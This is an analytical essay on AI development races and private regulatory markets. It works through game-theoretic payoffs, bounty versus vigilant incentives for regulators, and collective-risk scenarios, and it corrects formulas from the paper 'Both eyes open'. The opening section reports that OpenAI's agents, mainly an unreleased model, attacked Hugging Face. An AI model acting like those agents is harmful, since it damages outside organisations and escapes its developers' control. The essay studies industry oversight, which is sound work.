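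OpenAI voluntarily postponed training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By then it had an accident to investigate and a reputation to repair, so OpenAI itself got much of the benefit of stopping. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened and would mostly hurt others.

Amodei urged every frontier developer in September to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. In the terms of the formula, he was asking firms to count losses that were not theirs. His essay proposed three steps:

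- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts get the kind of access that employees have, check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone.
- **Coordination in democratic countries:** developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some forms of this agreement raise legal problems and need government support.
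- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify compliance.

Anthropic acted alone on inspection but treated limits on speed as a matter for the industry and governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This supports Amodei's claim that a good example can spread. Elon Musk of xAI also backed the call for pacing, but thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased model.

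The same companies kept raising money to build more capable systems. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but questions whether the industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A limit on every company could help the leader stay ahead, so Anthropic may gain from the proposal even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

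By November, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. thezvi doubts that developers are giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and find such access expensive and inconvenient. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but their presence alone does not slow it down.

Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he now asks for legislation. His November essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may build its own successors without human control, and rules on the pace of development. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants existing liability law to stay in force but does not think it can ensure safety by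 itself.

The developers' conduct fits the formula fairly well. They acted alone when restraint required little sacrifice or when they had just had an accident, but they made slowing their progress, a bigger sacrifice, conditional on what other developers did. The cases are few, though, and much of the evidence about motives comes from the companies themselves.

### What oversight has to achieve

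The same arithmetic explains why a developer might sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. Suppose a disaster would now cost each of the five firms 30, and the measure still costs a firm 1 and lowers its chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point. A firm that adopts the measure alone pays 1 and saves 0.3 in expected losses. If all five adopt it and their risks add up, each pays 1 and saves 1.5, so every firm gains from the common rule, as do outsiders.

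Firms could try to agree on such a measure privately, but competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. A statute avoids this problem, as Thomas notes, and also binds the companies that would have refused to sign. It does not bind developers abroad, but Amodei, as thezvi summarises him, thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

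The rule's value depends on what it costs and how well the measure works. In the original example, where each firm loses 10 and outsiders lose 150, adoption by all five firms costs 5 and saves society 10. Inspection can therefore cost up to 5 in fees, staff time and further delay before the rule does more harm than good. If the measure lowers each firm's risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, it saves society 2.5, which is less than the cost of adoption, so the rule wastes money even if inspection is free. To distinguish these cases, a regulator needs tests of how much the measure reduces risk, and for frontier AI those tests are still immature.

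The argument also leaves open who should do the inspecting. Thomas accepts its main premises but wants a single self-regulatory body for AI, modelled on FINRA, instead of a regulatory market.

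## A model of an AI race overseen by private regulators

A firm that would bear the whole loss from its own disaster may still take too little care if it is racing to reach the market first. *Both eyes open* uses a mathematical model to work out when private regulators do more good than harm. It adds these regulators, and a government that pays them, to a model of a race between AI firms from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The basic version leaves out harm to the public and disasters that hurt every firm.

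### The race between two firms

Two firms race to build a powerful AI system, and the first to finish wins a prize worth B. A safe firm needs W rounds of work. An unsafe firm skips precautions and works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. But with probability p_r, a disaster wipes out everything the unsafe firm has gained.

The model averages each firm's payoff over the length of the race. A prize won at the safe pace is worth v = B/W per round, and the same prize won s times sooner is worth sv. Two firms that finish together share the prize. Each firm's payoff depends on its own choice and its rival's:

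| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | v/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm | (1 − p_r)sv | (1 − p_r)sv/2 |

A safe firm gets nothing against an unsafe rival, because the rival always finishes first. Even if a disaster then destroys the rival's gains, the safe firm does not receive the prize.

In Han and colleagues' model, firms also earn a small income each round, safe firms pay for their precautions, and unsafe firms lose income if someone exposes them. These amounts hardly matter when the prize is large and can be won soon. With v = 100, an income of 4 and a safety cost of 1, they change the payoffs by only a few points.

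### When competition selects the wrong behaviour

The model judges what society prefers by adding up the firms' payoffs. Two safe firms produce v between them, and two unsafe firms produce (1 − p_r)sv. Society therefore prefers safety when 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which means

**p_r > 1 − 1/s**

If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, society prefers safety once the risk exceeds 0.33.

Firms may choose to be unsafe even when both would earn more by being safe. Suppose that s is 1.5, the risk is 0.6 and v is 100. A firm with a safe rival earns 50 if it is safe and 60 if it is unsafe. A firm with an unsafe rival earns 0 if it is safe and 30 if it is unsafe. Each firm therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both end up unsafe and earn 30 each, when they would have earned 50 each if both had been safe.

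At a slightly higher risk of 0.7, a firm may choose to be unsafe because it doesn't trust its rival to be safe. A firm facing a safe rival earns 50 by being safe and only 45 by being unsafe, so if both firms are safe, neither has a reason to change. But a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe can expect an average of 25 from being safe and about 34 from being unsafe.

This even-odds comparison gives the model's second threshold. A safe firm averages v/4 across the two kinds of rival, and an unsafe firm averages ¾(1 − p_r)sv. Safety does better when

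**p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)**

Firms that learn by copying one another tend to settle on the strategy that does better in this comparison, which game theorists call "risk-dominant". For s = 1.5, copying leads to safety only when the risk exceeds 0.78.

The two thresholds divide all possible races into three zones. *Both eyes open* averages some of its results over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and risks from 0 to 1, weighting every combination equally. The last column gives each zone's share of that range.

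| Zone | Risk if s = 1.5 | Risk if s = 4 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone: society prefers speed, and firms choose it | Below 0.33 | Below 0.75 | 60% |
| Dilemma zone: society prefers safety, but firms choose speed | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 27% |
| Compliance zone: society prefers safety, and firms choose it | Above 0.78 | Above 0.92 | 13% |

A rule that makes firms act safely raises welfare only in the dilemma zone. It changes nothing in the compliance zone and is overregulation in the innovation zone. The percentages don't measure how often real races fall into each zone, because nobody has evidence that every combination is equally likely. Han and colleagues connect this ignorance to the "Collingridge dilemma", which is that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until many people use it, and by then it is hard to control.

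### A race that society wants firms to run fast

The careless developer in the earlier welfare example worked four times as fast as a careful one and ran a 50 percent risk of disaster. If v = 100, a race between two firms with these figures gives the same totals as that example, so society again prefers speed, by 200 to 100. The race is well inside the innovation zone, since society would prefer safety only if the risk exceeded 75 percent.

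*Both eyes open* uses similar, purely illustrative figures for the danger that language models will spread misinformation. It puts the risk of disaster at about 50 percent. The speed advantage is large because developers would have progressed much more slowly if they had withheld their models until the models stopped confidently stating falsehoods. Most combinations close to these figures are outside the dilemma zone, so the paper expects regulation in this example to lead mainly to overregulation.

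The conclusion also depends on how the model values speed. Winning the same prize in a quarter of the time counts as four times as good. This makes sense for a firm that can go straight on to another race, but it exaggerates the value of speed for a technology that the world needs to invent only once. If society cared about getting the prize but not about when, two safe firms would produce B and two unsafe firms would produce (1 − p_r)B. Safety would then be better at any risk above zero, and the innovation zone would disappear.

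The dilemma zone depends on a different assumption, that a safe firm gets nothing when its unsafe rival has a disaster. If the safe firm could instead finish the race and collect the prize, then for s = 1.5, copying would lead to safety at any risk above 0.54, compared with 0.78 in the original model.

More competitors make the dilemma worse. With five firms in the same race and s = 1.5, Han and colleagues find that copying leads to safety only above a risk of 0.94, while society's threshold stays at 0.33. One unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe firm.

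If the prize is so distant that firms care mainly about their income in each round, the problem can reverse, and firms may settle on safe behaviour even where society would gain from more risk-taking.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied who competes with whom. When each firm had four fixed competitors, the results barely changed. But when a few firms had many competitors and most had only a few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer at almost every level of risk. They suggest that a government might influence a whole industry by regulating a well-connected minority. This approach is less helpful for frontier AI, where a handful of developers all compete with one another.

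### How firms and regulators learn

Both models use evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when players imitate successful ones. From time to time, a firm looks at another and may copy its strategy, rather than calculating the best one. If the other firm earns Δ more, the chance of copying it is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where β measures how strongly payoffs influence the decision.

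*Both eyes open* sets β at 0.02. At that value, a firm has a 50 percent chance of copying another that earns the same amount, a 55 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more, and an 88 percent chance of copying one that earns 100 more. Firms therefore often make mistakes when the difference in earnings is small.

Firms sometimes try a new strategy at random. The method assumes this happens so rarely that each new strategy either dies out or spreads to every firm before the next one appears. All the firms therefore behave alike almost all the time, and the method calculates how often the whole group switches from one strategy to another. In a group of 50 firms, a new strategy that is neither better nor worse than the old one has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over. A better strategy has a higher chance.

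The results give the share of time the group spends in each state over the long run. For example, a result of 30 percent unsafe behaviour means the firms were all unsafe about 30 percent of the time.

*Both eyes open* acknowledges that large AI companies probably plan further ahead than its imitation model assumes. It defends imitation as a first approximation because firms do not know what a new technology is worth and regulators do not know how hard the technology will be to test.

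### Adding private regulators

The full model has 50 AI firms and 50 private regulators. Each regulator first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator pays for skilled staff and better tools, and it detects an unsafe firm with probability p_h, which is 0.6 in the main results. A low-quality regulator saves that money but detects no unsafe firms.

The model then matches firms with regulators, and each firm sees its regulator's quality before deciding how to behave. Some firms are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they take precautions only under a high-quality regulator.

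When a regulator catches an unsafe firm, it slows the firm down to a fraction φ of the safe pace. The firm can still win, because progress in AI is unpredictable, but its chance against a safe rival is φ/(φ + 1). The main results use φ = 0.5, which makes that chance one in three.

A good regulator can make safety the better choice. The next table again covers the race in the dilemma zone, where s is 1.5 and the risk is 0.6.

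| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm, low-quality regulator | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm, low-quality regulator | 60 | 30 |
| Safe firm, high-quality regulator | 50 | 40 |
| Unsafe firm, high-quality regulator | 44 | 25 |

An unsafe firm with a high-quality regulator and a safe rival escapes detection 40 percent of the time and then earns 60 on average. The regulator catches it the other 60 percent of the time, leaving it a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 100. Its expected earnings are 24 + 20 = 44, which is less than the 50 it could earn by being safe, and a safe firm now earns more than an unsafe one whatever the rival does.

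The same regulator cannot deter firms in the faster race, where s is 4 and the risk is 0.5. An unsafe firm still earns more than a safe one, whether its rival is safe (100 versus 50) or unsafe (70 versus 40). The firms therefore stay unsafe, and the regulator only slows down those it catches.

In the model, a high-quality regulator loses 1 (r_h = −1) before any government payment, while a low-quality one breaks even (r_l = 0). Good testing is expensive, and AI firms may pay more to a regulator they expect to be lenient. Without government money, all regulators therefore tend to become low-quality. A flat payment to every regulator would not help, because the low-quality ones would receive it too.

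The model represents regulators' temptation to be lenient only through this difference in profit. Firms in the model cannot switch from a strict regulator to a lenient one, although the freedom to switch is central to the regulatory market Hadfield and Clark propose.

### Why bounties collapse

The government cannot observe a regulator's quality directly, so it has to base its payments on outcomes. The table compares a regulator's payoffs under bounties, which it earns by catching unsafe firms, and vigilant incentives, which it loses if it fails to catch them. The payment g is 1.2 under both schemes.

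| Firms' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | r_h = −1 | r_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | r_h + g·p_h = −0.28 | r_l + g·p_l = 0 | r_h + g·p_h² = −0.57 | r_l + g·p_l² = 0 |
| Conditionally safe | r_h = −1 | r_l + g·p_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g·p_l² = 0 |

p_l is a low-quality regulator's detection rate, which is zero in the main results. The squares presumably mean that a regulator keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both unsafe firms in a race.

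A good regulator deters the conduct that would earn it a bounty. This is a problem for bounties, which seem efficient because the government pays only for results. When firms are conditionally safe, a high-quality regulator catches nobody and has a payoff of −1, while a low-quality regulator breaks even. Other regulators then copy the low-quality one, and the firms go back to being unsafe.

A larger bounty does not solve the problem. At g = 2, a high-quality regulator surrounded by unsafe firms would earn 0.2, enough to attract imitators. Firms would respond by becoming safe, and the regulators would lose their income again. If low-quality regulators caught a few unsafe firms, bounties would make the problem worse, because the regulators that were least effective at deterring unsafe behavior would collect the most money.

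*Both eyes open* finds that bounties have almost no effect on how firms behave. It also objects to them on practical grounds, because regulators that need to find offenders may exaggerate or invent offences, and because treating AI companies as adversaries could alienate the safety advocates inside them. A reputation system can have the same fault if regulators gain trust, and so future customers, mainly by exposing firms.

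Many technology companies already pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws, and these schemes work well. But the companies offer the money themselves and usually face no penalty beyond the cost of fixing the flaw, so they have little reason to hide it. *Both eyes open* warns that the model's problem could return if a regulator punished companies based on bug-bounty reports.

### Why vigilant payments can work

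A vigilant payment rewards a regulator for deterring unsafe conduct even when there is nobody to catch. If firms are conditionally safe, a high-quality regulator earns r_h + g. A low-quality regulator earns r_l + g·p_l², because the firms take advantage of it and it usually loses the payment. Investing in quality is worthwhile when

**g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)**

With the model's numbers, the right-hand side is 1, so the payment has to exceed the extra cost of being a high-quality regulator. The government must pay more if low-quality regulators are harder to tell apart from high-quality ones. For example, if low-quality regulators detect half of the unsafe firms, g has to exceed 1.33.

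The model also assumes that the government always discovers the failures that regulators miss. Suppose instead that officials discover only a fraction q of the failures, and that low-quality regulators detect nothing. A low-quality regulator then keeps g(1 − q) on average, so high quality is more profitable only if g exceeds 1/q. If officials discover half of the failures, the payment must exceed 2. The paper's payment of 1.2 is large enough only if they discover more than 83 percent.

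If everyone planned ahead perfectly, a payment above 1 would make every regulator high-quality wherever good inspection deters firms. Imitation produces this result less reliably. Once all regulators are high-quality, conditionally safe firms behave just like always-safe firms, so chance may make every firm always safe. A low-quality regulator can then keep the payment without doing the work, earning 1.2 where a high-quality one earns 0.2. Other regulators copy it, and unsafe firms soon return.

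Recovery is slow because, under lax regulators, firms that are always unsafe behave just like conditionally safe ones, so conditional safety becomes common again only by chance. A regulator gains by improving only after that happens. Regulators are therefore high-quality for much of the time in the dilemma zone, but not all of it.

Regulators in this cycle also relax when there is little left to prevent, which could give critics of regulation some comfort. But new AI systems bring new dangers, and the public may think it is safe because inspectors exist. *Both eyes open* compares regulators that have stopped investing to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

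### Errors in the printed formulas

Both versions of *Both eyes open* contain apparent misprints that can reverse the conclusion about whether society prefers safety or speed. They use p for the chance that no disaster happens, 1 − p_r, and state that society prefers safety when p > 1/s, which would mean that society wants more caution when a technology is safer. In the race with s = 4 and a risk of 0.5, the printed rule favours safety, although speed produces 200 and safety only 100.

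The 2019 derivation by Han and colleagues gives p_r > 1 − 1/s, or equivalently p < 1/s. The imitation threshold has the same reversed sign. Cimpeanu and colleagues also place the dilemma zone between risks of 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), which agrees with the 2019 version.

The payoff for an unsafe firm against a safe rival is missing a factor of s. The part earned by escaping detection is printed as p(1 − p_h)v but should be p(1 − p_h)sv. Only the corrected payoff reproduces the 2019 threshold when regulators detect nothing. The earlier figures for firms under a high-quality regulator use this correction.

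Two smaller inconsistencies concern regulators:

- **A caught firm's chance of winning** is φ/(φ + s) in the text but φ/(φ + 1) in the table of payoffs. The table makes more sense against a safe rival, whose speed is 1.
- **The vigilant payment when firms are unsafe** depends on p_h² in the table. A high-quality regulator would then need a payment above 2.8 to do better than a low-quality one. The appendix reports that regulators already invest in quality at a payment of 2, which fits p_h without the square.

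The paper's main conclusions agree with the corrected formulas. It treats high risk as a reason for regulation, and it places the example with a risk of about 50 percent and a speed advantage of about four mostly outside the dilemma zone. The mistakes therefore seem to be in the printed text, not the simulations.

### What happens to welfare

With a detection rate of 0.6, a payment of 1.2 and φ = 0.5, vigilant incentives raise welfare in the dilemma zone and lower it slightly outside that zone. Welfare here means the AI firms' total payoff, which excludes users and the public. The scheme's costs still need a thorough accounting, which *Both eyes open* leaves to later research.

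Effective regulation can produce a large gain. In the race with s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, moving both firms from unsafe to safe development raises their total from 60 to 100. The market achieves this only while its regulators are good, so the average gain is smaller.

In the race with s = 4 and a risk of 0.5, a high-quality regulator does harm. If two firms are unsafe, the chance that at least one escapes detection is 64 percent, and they then produce an average total of 200. The regulator catches both in the other 36 percent of cases, for which the paper's formula gives a total of 33. Inspection therefore lowers the firms' average total from 200 to 140 without making either firm safe.

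Vigilant incentives avoid most of this loss because high-quality regulation is unprofitable there. High-quality regulators fail to deter the firms and often fail to catch them, which loses them the payment, so most become low-quality. An agency that always inspected thoroughly would not cut back in this way. But private regulators would cut back whenever inspection was unprofitable, even if the public badly needed it.

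Governments can worsen overregulation by paying regulators too much. *Both eyes open* finds that average welfare rises sharply once the payment exceeds 1, because good regulators can then survive in the dilemma zone. Much larger payments also keep them at work in the innovation zone, which increases the loss from overregulation.

The detection rate can also be too high. At the ideal rate, firms would choose safety exactly where society prefers it, and the paper's estimate of this rate is about 0.6. With the corrected payoffs, the ideal rate is √(6 + 2φ) − 2, which depends on the punishment but not on the speed advantage. It is 0.45 if regulators bar the firms they catch from the race (φ = 0), 0.65 if they slow them to half the safe pace (φ = 0.5), and 0.83 if they slow them to the safe pace (φ = 1). Regulators that catch few offenders therefore need harsher penalties.

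Banning offending firms altogether would require the least from inspectors, but *Both eyes open* argues that governments probably could not do it. Microsoft, for example, lost legal battles over anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets. The paper argues for slowing offenders down with extra checks and reserving a complete ban for truly reckless behaviour.

### How much the results depend on the assumptions

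The case for regulation can depend on whether faster development is more dangerous. If it usually is, many more races fall into the dilemma zone than if risk and speed were unrelated. *Both eyes open* notes that some people reject this view, because safety work may be more effective when the technology is closer and researchers understand it better.

If higher quality costs regulators no profit, high-quality inspection becomes normal everywhere, including in races where society would prefer speed. If low-quality regulators' extra profit is larger than the payment, vigilant incentives fail. These incentives also work less well if low-quality regulators catch some unsafe firms, or if firms and regulators often copy unsuccessful strategies.

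Another test splits the payment between the two schemes. The market collapses when 20 percent of the money goes to bounties but survives when 10 percent does. The collapse appears to result from a shortage of money rather than from the bounties themselves. Taking 20 percent from a payment of 1.2 leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, which is below the minimum of 1, while taking 10 percent leaves 1.08. With a total payment of 2, a 20 percent share for bounties would leave 1.6, enough to make quality financially worthwhile when firms are conditionally safe.

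Governments could also fine regulators that negligently let a disaster happen. In the model, a high enough penalty eliminates low-quality regulators at all but the lowest risks. But even good regulators miss 40 percent of unsafe firms. If they were fined for these failures too, they might leave the market.

Later studies using the same method support the general point about incentives. *Trust AI regulation* (Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues) includes the users who decide whether to trust an AI system, and finds that regulators must have incentives to regulate effectively. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the media and also uses language models to study the interactions. Han co-wrote both studies and the two earlier models, so the later studies do not provide independent confirmation.

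The most worrying result for frontier AI comes from reducing the number of firms from 50 to 10. Vigilant incentives still lower the risk, but less effectively. Good regulators become rarer in the dilemma zone, where society needs them, and more common where the risk is low. *Both eyes open* concludes that private inspection may no longer be enough to protect society from the systems of large companies. Reducing the number of regulators from 50 to 10 has no effect, although the model leaves out the ways regulators might compete.

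Group size matters because luck has more influence in a small group. Suppose a strategy always earns 10 less than the usual one, and a single firm tries it. With β = 0.02, the chance that the whole group eventually adopts it is about 1 in 29 in a group of 10 and about 1 in 100,000 in a group of 50. Firms in the smaller group therefore drift into bad strategies much more often, and regulators get a less consistent signal about whether good inspection is profitable.

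This test changes only how firms learn, since each race still has two competitors. It also leaves out collusion, which is easier when there are few firms. Frontier developers watch one another closely and employ people to plan ahead, so they may make fewer random mistakes than the model's ten firms. But their number is closer to ten than to fifty, the market size used for the main results.

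## When one firm's disaster harms every firm

In the basic race, an unsafe firm endangers only its own winnings. *Both eyes open* also tests collective risk, in which a disaster at one firm hurts every firm in the market. It uses the same regulators and vigilant payment as the main results.

When one firm's disaster harms every firm, the dilemma zone grows, which the paper attributes to disasters being more likely. Private regulators can also deter unsafe development more easily. The regulatory market is therefore much more likely to raise welfare, still defined as the AI firms' total payoff. These results depend on firms recognising the collective risk, a condition the paper mentions only in passing.

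The size of these effects is hard to check. The paper maps the change in welfare across different risks and speed advantages, but neither its account of the result nor the 2023 preprint of *Both eyes open* includes the payoffs used to produce the map. The calculations below are therefore a reconstruction based on the simplest assumption that fits the paper's description.

### A reconstruction of the payoffs

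Suppose each unsafe firm independently has a probability p_r of causing a disaster, and any disaster wipes out both firms' gains. Two unsafe firms then keep their gains only if neither causes a disaster, which has probability (1 − p_r)². In the race with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, that probability is 16 percent. Each firm would have a 40 percent chance of keeping its gains if its rival's disasters could not hurt it.

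| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe, confined loss | Rival is unsafe, collective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm | 60 | 30 | 12 |

A safe firm with an unsafe rival still gets nothing. It would have lost the race anyway, so it has no winnings to lose in a disaster.

Two safe firms produce v between them and two unsafe firms produce (1 − p_r)²sv. Society therefore prefers safety when

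**p_r > 1 − 1/√s**

For firms that copy one another, the test is again which strategy earns more when the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe firm averages v/4, and an unsafe firm averages ½(1 − p_r)sv + ¼(1 − p_r)²sv. Safety does better when

**p_r > 2 − √(1 + 1/s)**

Both thresholds are lower than before, but society's has fallen further. The last two columns show how much of the earlier range each zone covers, with speed advantages from 1 to 5 and risks from 0 to 1.

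| Zone | Risk if s = 1.5 | Risk if s = 4 | Share, collective risk | Share, confined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | Below 0.18 | Below 0.50 | 38% | 60% |
| Dilemma zone | 0.18 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 44% | 27% |
| Compliance zone | Above 0.71 | Above 0.88 | 18% | 13% |

The dilemma zone grows in the reconstruction, as it does in the paper. Most of the growth comes from races that used to be in the innovation zone, where a rule that made firms safe would have been overregulation.

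The race with s = 4 and a risk of 0.5 is now exactly on the border where safe and unsafe development are equally good for society. Two unsafe firms produce 0.25 × 400 = 100 on average, down from 200, and two safe firms also produce 100. If the risk were slightly higher, safety would be better.

Despite this tie, the firms' combined total would be highest if one raced unsafely and the other held back. The unsafe firm would then produce 200 on average, because it would win the prize just as quickly and only one firm could cause a disaster. But neither firm would volunteer to hold back. The calculation also leaves out the public, who might object to a 50 percent risk of disaster or to one company controlling the technology.

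### Why shared danger does not make firms careful

Even when a rival's accident could ruin a firm, being unsafe is still the better choice in the table, whatever the rival does. It earns 60 instead of 50 against a safe rival and 12 instead of 0 against an unsafe one. Collective risk makes the outcome worse when both firms are unsafe, but it doesn't give either firm an incentive to be safe.

Under these assumptions, a firm that knew what its rival would do would make the same choice as if a disaster harmed only the firm that caused it. An unsafe rival may ruin the firm whether or not the firm is careful, so the rival's risk reduces the payoffs from being careful and being careless in the same proportion.

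The imitation threshold falls for a different reason. Sharing the harm greatly reduces the good return that recklessness earned against a reckless rival. The comparison between recklessness and safety therefore depends more on how each performs against a safe rival, where high risks favour safety. Firms that copy one another become somewhat more careful, but for s = 1.5 the threshold falls only from 0.78 to 0.71.

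More competitors widen the gap. If any of N unsafe firms can ruin them all, society prefers safety when

**p_r > 1 − s^(−1/N)**

With five firms and s = 1.5, this threshold is only 0.08. If each firm has a 10 percent risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. The five firms then produce 0.59 × 150 = 89 on average, less than the 100 they would produce safely. If each firm risked only its own gains, they would produce 135, and speed would be better for society. Whether a 10 percent risk justifies regulation or counts against it can therefore depend on whether losses spread.

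Imitation does little to close this gap. In the five-firm race, firms that copy one another end up choosing safety only when the risk is above about 0.88. The dilemma zone therefore runs from 0.08 to 0.88, compared with 0.33 to 0.94 when losses are confined to one firm.

### How much easier deterrence becomes

Regulators can reduce collective risk by deterring firms from being unsafe and by stopping an unsafe firm before it ruins the others. Stopping a firm depends on timing, because an inspector may discover the problem only after the firm has released a dangerous model or lost control of one.

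*Both eyes open* appears to assume the better case. In its payoff table, an unsafe firm risks losing everything in a disaster only if the regulator doesn't catch it. The next table gives the detection rate at which firms that copy one another would switch to safety if regulators barred the unsafe firms they caught from the race.

| | s = 1.5, risk 0.6 | s = 4, risk 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confined loss | 0.24 | 0.68 |
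| Collective risk, caught firms become harmless | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Collective risk, caught firms can still cause a disaster | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Deterrence becomes easier in the slower race. In the faster race it barely changes, and it becomes slightly harder if the inspector arrives too late to prevent a disaster. A safe firm then gains less when the regulator catches its rival, because the rival's disaster may still ruin it.

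Under the reconstructed payoffs, systemic risk also raises the ideal detection rate, although the paper says that its suggestions about payments, detection and penalties stay broadly the same. For regulators that slow offenders to half the safe pace, the ideal rate was about 0.65 when losses were confined. Even if caught firms become harmless, it rises to about 0.71 when s is 1.5 and 0.82 when s is 4. The rate rises because society now wants safety at much lower risks, where firms have more to gain from speed.

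A regulator with a detection rate of 0.6 therefore does not cover all of the enlarged dilemma zone. With s = 1.5, it deters firms only above a risk of about 0.38, although society prefers safety above 0.18. The gap is much smaller when losses are confined to one firm, because the regulator then deters firms above 0.41 and society prefers safety above 0.33.

Inspection may still be useful when it deters no one. For example, in the race with s = 4 and a risk of 0.5, firms remain unsafe even under a high-quality regulator. With confined losses, inspection lowers their average total from 200 to 140. With collective risk, it raises the total from 100 to 124 if caught firms can no longer cause a disaster. When the regulator catches only one firm, it removes one of the two possible causes of disaster, and the other firm can still win quickly. But if caught firms can still cause a disaster, inspection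 lowers the total from 100 to about 67.

The vigilant payment gives private regulators little reason to invest in quality in this race. Their withdrawal was beneficial when a disaster harmed only the firm that caused it, but when the risk is collective, society may lose inspections that would have raised welfare.

### One shared shock or several separate triggers

Han and colleagues seem to contradict all this. They report that the boundaries between the three zones stay the same when setbacks affect every firm in the race, as long as firms can win the prize soon.

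Their paper's model of a shared disaster explains this. In its supplementary analysis, unsafe firms still lose everything in a disaster, but a safe rival also loses a fraction γ of its payoff. If γ is 0, only unsafe firms lose, and if γ is 1, the safe rival loses everything too. The chance that two unsafe firms keep their gains is still 1 − p_r, which fits a single shock that strikes both at once. Two independent triggers would give (1 − p_r)².

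In this version, sharing the loss hurts only a safe firm that is already losing the race. Such a firm was not going to win the prize, so it can lose only its small income from each round. With the paper's usual figures, a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and s = 1.5, this income is 0.6 if nobody detects the unsafe rival. A fully shared disaster with a risk of 0.6 would reduce it to 0.24 on average. This loss of 0.36 is too small to matter much to firms choosing between payoffs such as 50 and 60.

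Society's threshold stays the same because it comes from comparing a race in which every firm is safe with one in which every firm is unsafe. Neither race includes a safe firm that another firm's disaster could harm. The same is true with five firms, since the risk stays at p_r however many of them are unsafe.

The two papers can therefore both be right about their own versions of the model. *Both eyes open* attributes the larger dilemma zone to more likely disasters, which makes sense if each unsafe firm adds a separate trigger. A single common shock would not change the zone. The paper's wording supports the reconstruction, although other payoffs could produce a similar pattern.

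Reality is probably somewhere in between. In the earlier example of two models that each have a 10 percent chance of failing, a shared cause makes it more likely that both fail, but it lowers the chance that at least one fails from 19 percent to 10. If a single failure is enough to ruin everyone, a shared cause therefore lowers the risk of ruin.

If ρ is the correlation between the two firms' disasters, the chance that neither has one is (1 − p_r)² + ρp_r(1 − p_r). In the race with s = 4 and a risk of 0.5, two unsafe firms therefore produce an expected total of 100 + 100ρ. A correlation of 0.5 raises that total to 150, which again makes speed better for society. The effect is the same if the disasters are independent but each one wipes out only half of the other firm's gains.

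The right assumption depends on the danger. A political backlash could follow an accident at any developer, so each careless firm probably adds to the risk. A flaw in a training method that all developers use is closer to a common shock.

### When the prize is far away

Han and colleagues do find that sharing the loss makes unsafe behaviour more common when the prize is so distant that firms care mainly about their income in each round. A careful firm that meets a careless one has income worth protecting, and when losses are shared, it loses that income in a disaster it did nothing to cause.

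With no detection and the same market value, safety cost and speed advantage, firms that are always safe do better than unsafe ones when the risk exceeds 0.64 if losses are personal, or 0.74 if they are fully shared. The paper concludes that holding unsafe firms responsible for bad outcomes helps restrain them, at least in long races.

It also finds that sharing the loss can raise welfare in these races by discouraging excessive caution. This caution comes largely from firms that begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. In the same example, these firms hold out against unsafe ones when the risk is above 0.25, although society prefers safety only above 0.50. Sharing the loss raises the firms' threshold to 0.50, which matches society's.

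This last result seems to depend on an omission in the printed payoffs. The paper says that a firm's risk grows with the share of rounds in which it is unsafe. A firm that copies an unsafe rival is unsafe in almost every round, but the payoffs give it no risk of its own. If the firm carried that risk, its threshold would already be 0.50 when losses are personal, and sharing losses would bring no such benefit in this example.

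### Whether firms recognise the shared risk

The condition in *Both eyes open* that firms recognise the collective risk matters more than its brief mention suggests. If firms know their own risk but believe that a rival's disaster would not affect them, they behave as if losses were confined to the firm that has the disaster, while society's threshold reflects the real danger. For s = 1.5, the dilemma zone then extends from 0.18 to 0.78. Across the whole range, it covers about 48 percent of races, compared with 44 percent when firms recognise the shared risk.

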